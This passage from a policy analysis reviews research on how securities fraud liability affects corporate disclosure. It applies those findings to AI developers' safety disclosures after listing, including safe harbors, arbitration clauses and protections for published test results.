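| Terrible news | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Mildly bad news | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
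| Total | 80 | 19 (24%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Field, Lowry and Shu, in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, jointly estimated how the risk of a suit affects disclosure and how disclosure affects the risk of a suit. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers suits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. Billings and Cedergren got a clearer result by matching companies that had faced earnings-related suits with similar companies that had not. Silence and insider selling each raised the risk of a suit, and the two together raised it more than either alone. A warning still gave some protection even when managers had sold shares first.

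Timing also seems to matter. According to IR Impact's *Serve bad news fast* (2011), companies that waited until the last few weeks of a quarter to admit they would miss analysts' expectations were far more likely to be sued than companies that did so in the first few weeks. One of the researchers, Dain Donelson, conceded that they could not observe when each company had learned the news.

The later of these studies suggest that fraud liability produces candor, but they have a limitation that matters a great deal for AI safety. A company must publish disappointing earnings within weeks, so its manager can only choose whether to disclose them early. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep a failed sabotage test to itself for years.

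### What companies did when the legal risk changed

Another approach is to watch what companies do when suing them becomes harder or easier. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 Act that created the safe harbor. After the Act, more of the companies issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of a lawsuit, and the forecasts were no less accurate. Stanford Business School (1998) described an earlier version of the study, based on 1,178 forecasts, and reported that the increase came mainly from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news.

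These results support the argument that fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet. But the Act applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and technology companies may simply have had more to forecast in 1996 than in 1994. *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015), by contrast, reports that companies that disclosed more after 1995 faced higher litigation costs, and suggests that the Act may have chilled public disclosure.

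Companies also grow more guarded after a lawsuit. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) followed companies in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or publish forecasts. The forecasts they still published covered shorter horizons and included numbers less often, and any numerical ranges were wider. These forecasts were just as accurate as before, so managers had not lost the ability to predict earnings and seem to have decided to disclose less.

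Lowry's *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* accepted that the drop in disclosure was robust but questioned how much can be learned from it. One difficulty is that a company that has just paid to settle a suit may react quite differently from one that only fears a suit.

The best evidence for candor comes from California and neighboring states, which fall under the Ninth Circuit. In 1999 that court ruled, in a case about the computer maker Silicon Graphics, that investors suing for fraud had to plead facts strongly suggesting "deliberate" recklessness. Other courts accepted ordinary recklessness. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, used the ruling as a natural experiment. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the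 study matched 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar companies elsewhere and compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after.

Class actions fell by 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits. Companies in the two groups had published about the same number of earnings forecasts before the ruling, but three years later Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. Most of the effect was on forecasts of bad news. In 2007 the Supreme Court's ruling in *Tellabs* made the standard more uniform across the country, and forecasting in the Ninth Circuit rose again. The reversal is persuasive because a local slump in the technology industry might explain the first change but would not easily explain both.

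Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, separately found that the quantity and quality of voluntary disclosure in the Ninth Circuit rose and fell with legal risk. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, although both covered the same region.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the opposite when they studied another kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues managers on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. Boards usually refuse, since the shareholder often wants to sue the directors too.

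After these laws passed, companies incorporated in the states concerned increased their disclosure relative to other companies:

- Earnings forecasts rose by about 12%, using a logarithmic measure across 30,873 company-years.
- Management's discussion in the 10-K grew about 7% longer.
- Voluntary 8-Ks rose by about 8%.

Good and bad news rose by similar amounts, and the forecasts became more precise. Bourveau and colleagues gave two explanations: managers had less to fear from speaking, and shareholders who had lost the power to sue may have demanded more information instead.

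The finding depends on the laws having made derivative suits rarer. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, collected derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on them. Toynbee (2021), a coauthor of that paper, explains that such suits were rare in these states before and after the laws, and that small changes to the statistical model altered the results for disclosure. Bourveau and colleagues had checked that disclosure did not start rising in the year before adoption, but their main result on forecasts rests on only the last five states to adopt. On balance, their study is fairly weak evidence that liability produces silence.

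### Why the results conflict

The studies measure different reductions in legal risk, and those reductions reward different behavior.

| Change in the law | Suits affected | What companies did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 Act | Harder to sue for fraud, and especially over forecasts | Published more forecasts |
| 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling | Harder to sue for any fraud in that region | Published fewer forecasts, mainly of bad news |
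| 2007 Supreme Court ruling | Easier to sue for fraud in that region | Published more forecasts |
| State demand laws | Meant to make derivative suits harder | Published more, or showed no reliable change |

The safe harbor reduces the legal risk of making a forecast but doesn't protect a company that stays silent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling protected companies whether they spoke or concealed, so managers had less fear of a suit and less reason to disclose bad news early. This distinction largely explains why the two affected disclosure differently, though it isn't perfect, because the 1995 Act also made every kind of fraud harder to plead.

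According to Toynbee, derivative suits that don't accompany another kind of suit mostly concern matters such as excessive pay, unwise mergers and deals between managers and the company. A law that discourages them might change how managers behave without much affecting what they tell investors.

Fear of liability may also discourage optimistic forecasts that could turn out wrong while encouraging early warnings of losses. A study that counts all forecasts together combines these two effects, so its result depends on which kind of forecast was more common in the sample. Schantl and Wagenhofer have built a theoretical model of private litigation to try to reconcile the US findings.

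None of this work covers safety disclosures. Earnings forecasts are unusual because they contain a number, analysts ask for them, and everyone learns within months whether they were right. A warning that a model might escape its developer's control has no date, and investors may never find out whether it was too mild. The safety disclosure most like an earnings forecast is probably an announcement that a safety problem will delay a product. The Ninth Circuit results suggest that a developer that seriously fears lawsuits would make that announcement sooner.

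### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

The best study of written warnings is Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2014). They estimated each company's risk of a fraud suit, drew random samples of 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies, and read the risk factors in those companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2010. Until 2005 these warnings were voluntary in a 10-K, though a company that wanted the safe harbor had good reason to include them.

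The median risk section at high-risk companies grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At low-risk companies, the median did not exceed 600 words until the SEC required companies to disclose risk factors, then rose sharply. Companies added warnings when their legal risk increased but did not remove them when it fell. Deleting an old warning saves almost nothing, and lawyers don't want to be responsible for removing one that turns out to matter.

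Nelson and Pritchard also measured how much text companies copied from the previous year. They broke each risk section into overlapping three-word sequences and divided the number of sequences common to both years by the number that appeared in either. A score of 1 means the company changed nothing, while two unrelated companies typically scored about 0.01. The median was 0.61 at high-risk companies and 0.77 at low-risk ones, so high-risk companies revised their warnings more.

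The score has a weakness, which a short example shows. If a developer changes "our safeguards may fail" to "our safeguards may sometimes fail," only one of the four sequences appears in both versions:

1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

By this measure the company has rewritten most of its warning, yet investors have learned almost nothing new.

A better test is whether the warnings predict anything. Before the SEC mandated risk sections in 2005, the shares of high-risk companies with unexpectedly long risk sections tended to be more volatile over the following year and to move more with the market. Low-risk companies showed no such pattern. After the mandate, this difference between the groups disappeared, although longer sections went with more volatile shares in both.

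Nelson and Pritchard summarize other studies with similar findings. Campbell and colleagues found that longer risk sections in 2005 to 2008 were followed by higher volatility. Kravet and Muslu found that when a company added sentences about risk, trading increased around the filing date and analysts' revisions became more varied. These are correlations, and a company that knows its business is risky will write more about risk. Still, pure boilerplate would not predict volatility, and it would be odd for investors to trade on it.

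The research therefore supports a limited complaint about risk factors, not the view that they are worthless. Investors can roughly judge how risky a company is from the length of its risk factors, but length doesn't help them tell which warnings to worry about.

### Many broad warnings, few specifics

If both lawyers are partly right, fraud liability should produce documents with many general warnings and few checkable facts. The evidence for the first half of that prediction is good. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies in the Ninth Circuit cut back on negative forward-looking statements, especially about risk, after the circuit's 1999 ruling. Their financial reports also became easier to read than those of companies elsewhere, at a time when reports everywhere were getting harder to read. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate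 Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues) also found that readability improved in the Ninth Circuit after the ruling.

Together with the work by Houston and colleagues, this finding shows that the same ruling, which reduced the threat of liability, led companies to publish fewer forecasts of bad news and fewer defensive warnings. Liability had apparently been producing both useful early notice and padding.

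Nelson and Pritchard seem to disagree with Fu and colleagues about readability, since they found that high-risk companies wrote clearer risk factors than low-risk ones before 2005. But they compared different companies and looked only at the risk sections, while Fu and colleagues tracked whole reports before and after a legal change. When Nelson and Pritchard looked at changes in legal risk, they found no link with readability. Both teams' results are compatible with a company writing reasonably clear warnings in a report that is hard to read as a whole.

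Nelson and Pritchard measure readability with the Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. It adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of long words and multiplies the total by 0.4. Anthropic's 61-word sentence on extinction would score over 24 on its length alone.

The evidence that liability discourages specifics is more mixed. The companies Rogers and Van Buskirk studied gave vaguer forecasts after a suit, and Skinner found that companies tended to give good news in figures and bad news in words. But Stanford Business School reported that forecasts became more detailed after the safe harbor took effect, particularly at computer and software companies, so protection from suits can lead companies to be specific again. None of these studies counted the checkable facts in a risk factor, such as failure rates or dates. Anthropic's prospectus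 fits the prediction only partly, because the company disclosed some damaging facts about its models but gave few rates.

### AI developers before and after filing

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether an AI developer's system cards, blog posts or staff speech changed as it prepared to list. Anthropic's shares have traded for less than three weeks, so there is very little data on what it does as a listed company.

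The anecdotes do not show Anthropic falling silent. It submitted its confidential draft in June and published three incidents involving its own models in July, although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look for them. Its staff spoke about extinction before and after the draft. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", and Hubinger and Marks posted their views in September while still employed there.

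State of AI noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response to the September posts, and read this as a sign that events had moved faster than the company could respond. The limits on publicity before an offering could also explain the silence. If that pattern continued, researchers would find more caution if they measured only official statements, but none if they measured staff posts.

A proper test would compare Anthropic with a developer whose legal position did not change. Google has belonged to a listed company throughout, so it would serve better than OpenAI, which is preparing its own filing. Researchers could count the numerical safety results in each system card. Suppose the average fell from 40 to 30 at Anthropic after it listed, and from 36 to 32 at Google over the same period:

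(30 − 40) − (32 − 36) = −6

The listing might then account for a drop of six results per card. Subtracting Google's change would help remove the effects of industry trends and of laws, such as SB 53, that apply to both companies. But with only one newly listed developer, researchers could not separate the effect of listing from anything else that happened at Anthropic that year. They would also have to check whether the missing results were informative, since a developer might drop ten trivial tests and add one important one.

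### What would change the incentive

Requiring investors to arbitrate federal securities claims would greatly reduce private liability. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up a company's registration statement over such a requirement. Its staff had long resisted these clauses, and in 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped one from its planned IPO after objections.

Delaware had already moved in the other direction with an amendment to its corporate law, in force since August 2025. Companies that restrict where shareholders can bring such claims must allow those claims in at least one Delaware court. Lawyers generally read this as a ban on compulsory arbitration. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so it could not easily require arbitration. It could try to reincorporate in another state or argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Delaware's rule, but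 a court would have to settle that argument.

Arbitration clauses usually prevent investors from suing as a class. An investor who lost $15 a share on 200 shares has a $3,000 claim, which would not cover the fee of an expert on share prices. Pension funds could still afford to bring their own claims, and the SEC could still sue. But arbitration is mostly private, so other investors would learn less from internal documents that now come out in court. The Ninth Circuit evidence suggests that companies protected by these clauses would write shorter warnings and release less bad news early. For an AI developer, the shorter warnings would not make up for the lost news, because padding wastes readers' time while a hidden test result could matter a great deal.

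More liability would not automatically produce candor either. Suppose that disclosing a bad test result would cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales, and that hiding it would cost $3 billion in damages and lost trust if it came out:

20% chance of discovery: 20% × $3 billion = $600 million

50% chance of discovery: 50% × $3 billion = $1.5 billion

A company that counted only the money would hide the result in the first case and disclose it in the second. The SEC or Congress could raise the penalty, but the company and its insurers pay most settlements, so the manager who chose to keep quiet rarely pays. Raising the chance of discovery is probably more effective. Embedded evaluators and employees who can safely report to the SEC both do that without giving the company a reason to add pages of warnings.

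A Supreme Court ruling for Robinhood would slightly weaken the incentive to be candid, because it would give a company drafting its prospectus more reason to say nothing about a difficult subject.

Another option is to protect safety statements that a company makes in good faith. SB 53 has an exception of this kind, but it applies only to California's penalties and would not stop an investor from suing. Congress did something similar in 1998, when companies were afraid to tell one another whether their computers would work in the year 2000, by making suits over such statements much harder to win. In securities cases, though, it did not protect statements in SEC filings or in material that accompanied an offer of shares.

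A version of the 1995 safe harbor for forecasts might protect an AI developer from private suits over a safety test result that it published with the date and method, unless it knew the result was false. Researchers could then report 12 failures in 4,000 runs without worrying about a suit if a later test found 30. The 1995 safe harbor is a mildly encouraging precedent, since forecasts became more common after it took effect and were no less accurate. But investors can compare an earnings forecast with actual earnings at the end of the quarter, and they have no such check on an estimated probability of catastrophe.

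A broad shield from liability could also protect executives who carelessly call a model harmless as fully as those who carefully report its failures. Congress could limit this problem by protecting only statements about test results that an outside evaluator, such as METR, had been free to check and publish, including any failures. A developer that kept its tests in-house would still have to defend its statements under the ordinary fraud rules.
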